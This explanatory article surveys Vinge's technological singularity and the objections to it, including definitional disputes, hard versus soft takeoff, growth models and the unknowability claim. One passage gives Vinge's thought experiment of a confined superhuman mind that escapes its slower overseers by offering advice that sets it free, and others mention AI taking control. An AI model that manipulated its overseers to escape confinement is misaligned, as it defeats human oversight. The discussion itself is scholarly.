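# Objections to Vinge's Technological Singularity

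## What did Vinge claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology creates minds more intelligent than humans, and change then becomes too fast and extensive for humans to follow. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. Economists, technologists and philosophers have objected to the idea since the 1990s. Some say that the word has no settled meaning, others that intelligence cannot compound as Vinge supposed, and others that past growth provides little evidence for the idea.

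Vinge recalled in 2001 that he first used the phrase on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints both passages in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge (1993) gave the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay written for a talk that NASA had asked him to give. He used "the Singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence and the change that follows. Superhuman intelligence here means a mind of any kind that far surpasses the best humans at intellectual work.

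### From better hardware to a runaway

The essay starts with four ways in which such a mind might come about. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but this reason is weakened by the fact that the first three, by his own account, depend largely on better computer hardware and so could fail together.

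Joining people to machines, which Vinge called intelligence amplification, seemed to him a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. He thought that even in 1993, a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge also based his date largely on hardware. Computers had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and from that trend he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for the past thirty, so Vinge gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think hardware would be enough, because the software would probably take many false starts. He therefore expected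 thinking machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Vinge saw little doubt that if researchers could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. The essay gives no separate argument for this step, though faster chips would at least give a faster machine. He claimed that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human minds did the research, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

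Vinge supports his prediction of a runaway with an analogy to evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test every variation on living creatures. Humans can imagine what would happen if they did this or that, reject the bad options, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He thought that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals.

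The analogy is a fair reason to take one large jump in speed seriously, because one has happened before. It is much weaker support for a series of jumps at shrinking intervals. Vinge had only one earlier jump to reason from, and humans have been running what-ifs in their heads for a very long time without building a better brain.

He also argued that if the Singularity is possible, nobody can prevent it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids the research only ensures that someone else makes the advance first.

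The last step concerns human understanding. Vinge wrote that the Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had met this problem as a science fiction writer. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. Vinge still held this view in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he compared humans trying to imagine events beyond that point to a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

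### Fast minds and better minds

One of the essay's most useful distinctions turns up in an argument about prisons. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, had proposed to keep superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment. Imagine that you are a prisoner in your own house, with a thin line of data to the outside, and that your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time you would surely come up with a piece of helpful advice that happened to set you free. (At that ratio, a single week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner.)

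This prisoner has an ordinary human mind running on a faster clock, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought it would not, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different. He could say little about strong superhumanity itself. He guessed that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and that they could copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self would have no fixed size.

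The two notions support different parts of the argument. The analogy with natural selection is about speed, so it needs only a fast human-like mind. The claim that human models fail depends on quality: people could presumably follow the reasoning of a very fast human if they had the time to read it, but a dog will never follow a human's. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and he thought the best guesses about the world afterwards would start from the strong one. The essay doesn't explain how a merely fast mind would lead to a better one, though the remark about rewiring the dog comes closest.

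### What he took from Good and von Neumann

Vinge acknowledged that the mechanism is older than his essay. The British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good (1965) concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building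 one soon.

Good's deduction shows that such a machine could improve on itself, but not by how much or how long each round would take. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959, and finds a looser version in Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

The word "singularity" has a different source. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used it in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. That one sentence is the only evidence of what was said. Ulam did not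 put it in quotation marks, though he did quote a remark of von Neumann's just before it, so nobody can be sure how much of the wording is von Neumann's.

Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, only faster. Without superhuman minds, Vinge argued, such progress would end in a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. He therefore made Good's mechanism the cause of von Neumann's break in human affairs. He also added dates for the Singularity and routes to it that do not depend on a thinking machine. He was much more pessimistic than Good about control, and said that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

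### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge's 1993 essay is imprecise about speed. In it he predicts that the runaway will probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wonders what the world will look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished between a soft and a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff is over in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and gives no obvious warning. In an interview with the consultancy Roland Berger, *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he extended a hard takeoff to a few months and a soft one to decades, which is roughly how people now use the terms.

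Vinge had hopes for a soft takeoff and almost none for a hard one, which he likened to an avalanche or an earthquake. Most of his friends who talked about the subject thought the hundred-hour version was very unlikely. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, a 2008 interview, he told Orban that, reasoning by analogy, he found it less implausible than some people did.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

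Much of the later dispute depends on which kind of rapid growth an author has in mind. Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account that earns the same percentage of its balance each year. If a quantity x grows at 2% a year for ever, it keeps doubling about every 35 years. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no year differs in kind from any other.

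Growth is hyperbolic if the growth rate is itself proportional to x. If the rate is 2% times x and x starts at 1, growth begins at 2% a year, as before, but the rate rises to 4% when x reaches 2 and 8% when x reaches 4. In symbols, dx/dt = 0.02x², and the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t), where t is the time in years. The doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … is 50. So x passes every finite number before year 50, when the formula divides by zero.

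| Year | x at a constant 2% | x at 2% times x | Growth rate in the hyperbolic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 | 16% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula can at best describe growth leading up to the date at which its value becomes infinite. Actual growth must depart from the formula before then.

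The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date. It reaches infinity only if the generation time (the time one round of improvement takes) falls rapidly towards zero. Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" is consistent with either outcome. If successive generations of machines take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, halving each time, infinitely many generations fit into 20 years. If they instead take 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), each generation is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many generations never fit into a finite time.

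Vinge's essay contains no equation of these kinds. In it, Vinge describes an "exponential runaway", but strictly exponential growth has no singular date, and the shrinking time scale sounds more like hyperbolic growth. He partly clarified this in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he said he had chosen the name by analogy with mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". For example, the graph of the absolute value of x has a sharp corner at zero but remains finite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. His claim in the talk required only that the exponential growth of hardware continue long enough to produce humanity's successors.

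Vinge gave no equation for growth, so proving that nothing can grow to infinity does not refute him. His defenders also have no growth rate from him to compare with the data. People on both sides have supplied their own equations, which is one source of the later disputes.

### The links that critics attack

Some critics say that "singularity" covers so many different events that nobody could tell whether one had taken place. Others deny that technology can produce a superhuman mind, or at least that it will do so on anything like Vinge's schedule. The most common objection to a runaway increase in intelligence is that each gain may make the next one harder to find. Intelligence may also have a ceiling, in which case the process could stop not far above the human level. Economists ask whether historical growth shows the acceleration that a runaway would need, and what their own models would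 have to assume to produce it. Even a superhuman machine would have to wait for slower experiments, factories and institutions. Some critics who accept the rest of the argument still reject the conclusion that humans could predict nothing about the world afterwards.

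## What would count as a singularity?

### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson made the first organised attempt to clarify Vinge's concept. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that thousands of conversations about the Singularity had rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

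Thirteen of the 34, including Hanson, wrote comments. Among them were the science fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought he could build a superhuman machine himself if he had enough computing power and staff. The invitees who did not comment included I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky (one of the founders of AI research), and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Most of the commenters already took superhuman machines seriously, so their disagreement about the word did not come simply from dismissing the idea of such machines. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later republished eight of the comments in an anthology of transhumanist writing.

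### One word, several claims

Bostrom found at least three things that people might mean by "singularity". "Verticality" is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they all belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, one could say either that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but thought it worth clearing up to avoid misunderstandings. He also regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking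 further.

Machines could become superhuman without any acceleration. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a simple case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence follows a straight line, Y = a + bt, where a is the starting level, b the yearly gain and t the time in years. If all humans fall between 95 and 105 on some scale, a machine that starts at 0 and gains 5 points a year takes 19 years to reach the level of the least intelligent human and only two more to reach that of the most intelligent. People who notice few differences among machines below their own level would see a sudden leap, even though the machine had improved at a constant rate.

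Progress could also be fast without superhuman minds. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology (machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules) but no superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by present standards, but he didn't expect a singularity because the design problems would still be huge, and Vinge agreed.

Nielsen instead divided the idea into three hypotheses. His "Dominant AI Hypothesis" is that machines will, within a few decades, dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" is that nobody can make predictions beyond that point. The "Defeatist Hypothesis" is that there is no point in trying to predict, because new technology will achieve anything that physics allows. He thought the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. He pointed out that humans and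 bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and that superhuman machines might likewise settle in some niche that people don't care about. In that case, Bostrom's Superintelligence claim would be true, but the Dominant AI Hypothesis would be false.

Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He even allowed that people might fail to recognise a superhuman creation as intelligent and take it for another force of nature. This is awkward, because it means the Singularity could happen without anyone noticing. He had once suggested that, after the Singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. That would have been a fairly good test, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. One was to solve a computing problem that mathematicians have proved impossible to solve efficiently.

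Broderick passed on a third list, by Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators. It contains the "Transcension", in which people become something more than human and unknowable; the "Inflexion Point", where an S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off; and the "Wall" or "Prediction Horizon", after which the world is too strange to predict. The Inflexion Point is nearly the opposite of a runaway, because acceleration ends there. Two people could agree that the singularity will come in 2040 while one expects progress to take off that year and the other expects it to start slowing down.

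Some commentators wanted a new name. Peter McCluskey worried that the mathematical term "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden vertical jump instead of an S-shaped curve, and he suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" because he no longer expected a single event, and a horizon depends on the observer, can be entered at many points and keeps moving away. He added that the future had already become unpredictable for most people.

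In the email exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan argued that the Singularity had already happened. Companies build things, such as the Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, that no one person fully understands. A chief executive is an ordinary human whose decisions draw on far more processing than any human could do alone. On this view, language, writing, money and law produced superhuman beings long ago, and linking brains directly would only make these beings more efficient. Someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had already told Vinge that this version of the Singularity happened centuries ago.

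Vinge cannot easily dismiss Sullivan's argument, because one of his own four routes to superhuman intelligence was a computer network that wakes up together with its users. In his 2005 talk he also described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He could reply that a company is not a mind, or that people still understand companies well enough to run and regulate them. But the first reply needs a definition of a mind, which he never gave, and the second makes the loss of human understanding the test for a singularity.

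### Vinge's restatement

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He argued that creating superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence, if it exists, will bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge denied several times that anything would become infinite. Benford, a physicist and novelist, had objected that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. For example, if we subtract 0.0002x³ from the right side of the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = 0.02x², as a kind of friction that becomes important only when x is large, growth stops at x = 100, where the two terms are equal. Vinge did not dispute this. He told McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness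 of the name, and said he liked "the transcendence", despite its religious associations.

Vinge also treated Verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His restatement therefore makes Superintelligence the central one of Bostrom's three claims, leaves out Verticality, and keeps a milder form of Unpredictability. This is a real retreat from the 1993 essay, where he claimed that human models had to be discarded, although he said that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

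The restatement is also harder to refute than the essay. Vinge gave a range of dates in 1993, but the two points include only "another few years", and an event's failure to happen doesn't prove that it was never plausible. Vinge did not withdraw the dates, but a reader who takes the two points as his definition can no longer use the dates to test it.

On the email list, Michael Lorrey extended the horizon metaphor. He argued that people who approach the singularity will grow more intelligent on the way, so they will see further and still regard themselves as human. To them the singularity will always lie ahead, however much the world has changed. In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Vinge granted that someone who became greater than human would properly see a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity." "Horizon" sounded to him too much like earlier technical changes, which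 flexible human minds had absorbed, whereas he expected a difference like that between a chimpanzee and a human. The word also implied that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change too large for the metaphor.

This defence makes sense only for people who stay behind or stop being themselves. If Lorrey's people remain the same persons as they improve, Vinge's second reason no longer applies, and whether a singularity occurs depends on the observer.

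### Hanson gives up

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge repeated his two points and added that they left the world afterwards entirely unspecified. Vinge distinguished three outcomes: no Singularity (or none that anybody could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft one. Although he called it foolish to bet, he ranked his expectations: first, a very hard takeoff starting from a large number of small networked devices; second, no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity; and tied for third, amplified human intelligence and "Metaman", a gentle transition in which people and their machines together form one large organism.

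Hanson replied about half an hour later, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough for a discussion, but found that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would arrive and how fast things would change afterwards, but Hanson complained that these were not part of the concept and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

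Hanson was right about the definition but a little hard on Vinge. Vinge had given a reason to expect fast change, which was that machines can run simulations faster than brains can, and he had just ranked his scenarios in public. But he hadn't given a growth rate or a measure of progress, so Hanson had little to test. Five days earlier, Hanson had also told the list that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it.

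Participants in the discussion did not agree on a definition. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which a mathematician sees the Singularity as a failure of models, an economist as a rapid but knowable change, and a nanotechnologist as control over matter. In the last of the selected posts, Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

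### Later definitions

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools. The Accelerating Change school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, which let people predict when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil himself defines the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects it around 2045. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credited to Vinge, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong form holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge's two points are much weaker than that, and he had spent part of the 1998 discussion explaining why he disliked the word "horizon".

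Yudkowsky's own school is the Intelligence Explosion, which takes its name and mechanism from Good. For its strong form, Yudkowsky borrowed a condition from nuclear physics: each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is, for illustration, 1.1, then 100 improvements lead to 110 more, then 121, and the total grows without limit. If it is 0.9, they lead to 90, then 81, and the improvements die out after a total of about 1,000. This claim is much more definite than "big changes", although testing it would still require a way to count improvements.

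Yudkowsky argued that the weaker forms of the three claims support one another, but the strong forms tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends the present trend in computer chips to 2099 cannot also hold that the world after superhuman minds is unpredictable, or that such minds will make progress faster than the trend. He also objected to definitions without clear consequences. For example, he asked what follows from defining the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows down, and why that moment matters.

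In 2009 Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word, several of them in Vinge's 1993 essay alone. Besides those already mentioned, his list includes a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells came to form animals, a crisis in which a growing system becomes too complex to remain stable, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible. He added that a singularity might be local, with one small group pulling ahead, or global, and that people disagree about whether the word refers to an event, a process or a long historical trend. Some critics wanted to drop the word altogether. Sandberg was more worried that others would assume it meant a mathematical infinity, conclude that the whole idea was unphysical and stop reading. A later list, Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, has nearly twice as many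 meanings as his.

Academic authors have mostly responded by choosing one meaning. In a 2010 defence of the idea, the philosopher David Chalmers took the singularity to be Good's intelligence explosion and divided it into stages. AI is a machine with human-level intelligence, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. He expected AI within centuries and each later stage within decades of the one before. Observers could check these predictions, but Chalmers made every step conditional on the absence of "defeaters", such as disasters or a deliberate decision to stop, so a missed date would not necessarily prove him wrong.

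The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" for a point after which growth speeds up sharply, as improvements in computing spread through the economy. His definition doesn't mention minds. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, requires its defenders to name a quantity and claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a fundamental break in human history. The quantity he uses is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Vinge's two points do not count as a singularity hypothesis on Thorstad's definition, because neither includes a claim that anything accelerates.

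### Claims that it has begun

Public announcements have been much looser. On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far the result was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He noted that people still died of disease and robots were not yet walking the streets.

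By Vinge's definition, Altman was not claiming that the Singularity had happened. Something humanity is close to building does not yet exist, and systems smarter than people "in many ways" may still fall far short of the best humans in others. In *Past the event horizon*, Jeremy Kahn (2025), the AI editor of *Fortune*, instead explained the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is the start of Good's explosion. But elsewhere in his own essay, Altman describes the singularity as happening bit by bit along one smooth curve, which is Accelerating Change. His title, first line and later description therefore fit different definitions.

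The black-hole metaphor also implies a threshold that cannot be detected on the spot. A traveller who falls through the event horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing special. The horizon matters because there is no way back, and no local measurement can reveal that. Taken literally, Altman's sentence is about what can no longer be prevented, which could not be confirmed just by examining the systems of June 2025.

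Elon Musk went further in January 2026, when he announced on X that the world had entered the Singularity, without defining the term. If he meant Vinge's Singularity, somebody should be able to point to a superhuman mind. He may have meant only that technology was improving quickly, which was true but not very interesting. His claim is harder to dismiss if the takeoff is soft, since Vinge expected people to disagree about when a soft takeoff had begun.

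### What people would have to observe

The table gives each definition its most natural test.

| Definition | What people would have to observe | Could it turn out false? |
|---|---|---|
| The two points of 1998 | A mind far better than the best humans at intellectual work, then progress that people understand less well than earlier progress | Not by waiting, since there is no deadline; the 1993 essay supplies one, 2030 |
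| Verticality | Extremely fast technological development | Yes, once somebody fixes a measure, a threshold and a date |
| Unpredictability | Earlier forecasts fail, apart from those that follow from physics | Yes, but only afterwards, if forecasts about society succeed |
| Dominant AI | Machines dominate every area in which human superiority mattered | Yes, if humans keep one such area |
| Inflexion point | The pace of progress peaks and then falls | Only after a long wait, because a pause can look like a peak |
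| Accelerating change, strong form | Technologies arrive when the curves predict | Yes, whenever a predicted date passes |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, and each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size | Yes, if machines do the designing and the gains die out |
| Economic singularity | Economic growth speeds up sharply as computing improves | Yes, from ordinary economic statistics |
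| Companies as superhuman minds | Organisations do what no single person can grasp | No, they already do |
| Lorrey's receding horizon | Nothing, because nobody ever reaches it | No |

The complaint that nobody could tell whether a singularity had taken place is therefore true of only some definitions. It is fair against those in the last two rows, and against anyone who announces a singularity without saying which definition they mean. It is only partly fair against Vinge. People could probably recognise the event in his first point, provided that the machine did not resemble a force of nature. His second point has no agreed measure, so two honest observers could look at the same laboratory and disagree about how well humans understood its work.

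### Is the dispute merely verbal?

A good test of whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Suppose that in 2045 machines do all intellectual work far better than the best humans, the world economy grows at a steady 6% a year instead of 3%, and forecasters predict elections about as well as they do now. Vinge could say that the central part of his Singularity had arrived. Nordhaus would see one modest rise in the growth rate and no runaway growth, and someone who insisted on Unpredictability would say that no singularity had occurred. All of them could accept every fact about this world and disagree only about what to call it, so Bostrom was right on the question he actually asked.

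The argument between Vinge and Max More is partly about what counts as a Singularity. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that large improvements beyond human-level intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and that their effects would spread gradually through the economy. Vinge would have called the faster versions of this a soft takeoff, and so a Singularity. But they also disagreed about how fast the change would be. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, over hours or days, while More expected it to take years at least, so they would prepare for very different events.

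Porter had suggested keeping such questions apart by listing the assumptions on which the scenarios differ and giving each one its own axis in a grid. Bostrom's three claims, treated as yes-or-no questions, give eight possible futures, and people can estimate how likely each one is without mentioning a singularity. Supporters of the idea later did something similar. Muehlhauser (2012), a survey of the intelligence explosion, assessed separate claims, beginning with a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and then a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Somebody can accept the first claim and reject the second.

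The confusion matters most when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A machine that beat every human at mathematics would be strong evidence that superhuman minds are possible. It would be weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, and it wouldn't show that the future is unknowable.

Hanson's main disagreement with Vinge would remain even if neither used the word "singularity". Hanson thought humans could understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. Vinge's intuition was that they could not, though he admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view.

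## Would the world afterwards be unknowable?

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

*Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) records Vinge's boldest version of this claim, from an interview of about 1995. Vinge said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He similarly described the world afterwards to Blaschke as "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side".

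Max More's obituary of Vinge quotes an analogy Vinge liked to use. If you brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain to him in a day or two how the world works, and Vinge thought Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". People can still understand the results of technical progress so far once someone explains them, but Vinge expected superhuman minds to make the world as incomprehensible to people as ours is to a goldfish.

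"Unknowable" has at least three senses here. People may be unable to forecast what will happen, unable to follow an explanation of it even afterwards, or unable to imagine what it is like from within. Vinge's goldfish analogy is about explanation, because Twain could not have forecast 1997 but could have followed an explanation of it. The "opaque wall across the future" that Vinge described in 1993 is about forecasting, because science fiction writers ran into it when they tried to extrapolate. Vinge moved between these two senses without separating them.

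In *Re: The Singularity*, written in July 1998, a few weeks before the public discussion, Sullivan (1998) tried to separate Vinge's worry from the ordinary difficulty of predicting the future. He pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. He took Vinge to be worried about something worse, that people would be unable to imagine any possibilities at all. That would be a problem for a science fiction writer, who can write about a future that turns out to be wrong but has to be able to imagine one.

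### Is there a threshold that humans have already crossed?

Hanson's objection is the most damaging because it attacks the goldfish analogy itself. The analogy assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, and that no creature can understand another far enough above it. Hanson rejected this assumption. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish restricted systems from much more general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. On his account, a goldfish fails to understand humans mainly because it seems incapable of abstract thought about anything. Humans can think abstractly, so with enough knowledge about minds they should be able to grasp the general nature of a mind much more capable than their own.

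He added that some very stupid computer programs can deal with almost anything people explain to them in enough detail. He also did not think that one person's limits apply to humanity as a whole, since groups, like the companies Sullivan described, already manage things that no single member understands.

Hanson (1998) argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* that people can imagine many kinds of minds, each with its own advantages and disadvantages. If Vinge is right, minds that people cannot imagine will start to appear before many of the imaginable kinds have been created, and the unimaginable ones will be the important ones. Hanson instead expected foresight to fade gradually as the possibilities multiply, as it always has.

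Hanson's argument is weakest where it assumes that language was the last threshold. A goldfish does not know that it lacks abstract thought, and humans might lack something else without noticing. Hanson allowed that the best new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet. He saw little reason to think that humans could not develop or learn such concepts, though he admitted he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation.

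Sullivan had a more formal reason to think that no further threshold exists. Alan Turing described a universal machine, a simple device that can do any calculation any computer can, given the right program and enough memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same steps. So if a superhuman mind is a computer program, a person could in principle work through it line by line. "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," Sullivan wrote. He thought it slightly incoherent to use Turing's theory to argue that machines can think and then assume that the machine will do something beyond the theory, though he wasn't sure he could prove an inconsistency.

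People may be unable to do in practice what they can do in principle. Sullivan conceded that they might run out of memory, and they would also run out of time. If the machine performs 10^18 steps a second and a person performs one, a single second of the machine's thought would take the person about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Sullivan compared people to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day, so that each code is out of date before the old processor breaks it.

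A person could also follow the steps without understanding them, just as children can do long division correctly without knowing why it works. Sullivan's argument shows that humans differ from goldfish, which could not carry out the program in any amount of time, but it doesn't show that anyone could understand such a mind within a lifetime.

### What could people still forecast?

People might be able to forecast what a superhuman mind will achieve even if they cannot follow its reasoning. A weak chess player facing the world champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can be almost certain of losing, because the player knows the champion is trying to win.

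Bostrom argued that people will create the first superhuman minds, or perhaps become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. He expected such a mind to keep its most basic values and to have technology powerful enough to make the world conform to them. To forecast the outcome, he argued, one should ask who is likely to build the first superhuman mind and what those people value. He thought there might be a fairly small number of plausible answers, and that each would put the world on a "track" towards its own end state. He accepted that a mind could want only to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

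He also made two predictions without specifying what a superhuman mind would value. He expected such a mind to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent minds competed, he expected economics to predict some of their behaviour.

All this would be far more than a goldfish knows about people. But the argument from values works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but he treated failure as a serious mistake rather than the normal case. Vinge was much more pessimistic about control, and if he was right, knowing the builders' values will not help much. Bostrom also admitted that, even if we knew the values, it might be hard to calculate what kind of universe would satisfy them best.

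Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and did not require a prediction to be certain. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 US presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. A forecast can be useful if it identifies some futures as more likely than others, for example by ruling some out.

Physics already rules out many things that a superhuman mind might otherwise do. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so very likely no mind will ever signal faster than light. In 1982, researchers proved that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that existing theories may imply many more limits that nobody has noticed.

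Succinct Circuit Value, the computing problem that Nielsen cited against Vinge, sets another limit. The task is to work out a logic circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A short description can specify a circuit with 2^100 (about 10^30) parts, and theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently in general.

Nielsen's forecasts are safer than Bostrom's because they don't depend on what anyone wants, but they are less informative. A person who knows that nobody will ever travel faster than light still knows almost nothing about how people will live in 2100. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in the present world.

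Hal Finney, who took part in the email discussion, made the most modest objection. He started from a version of the analogy that used insects instead of goldfish. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans proves little. He thought a fairer test was whether an insect's built-in model of the world predicts humans in as much detail as the insect needs, and it often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

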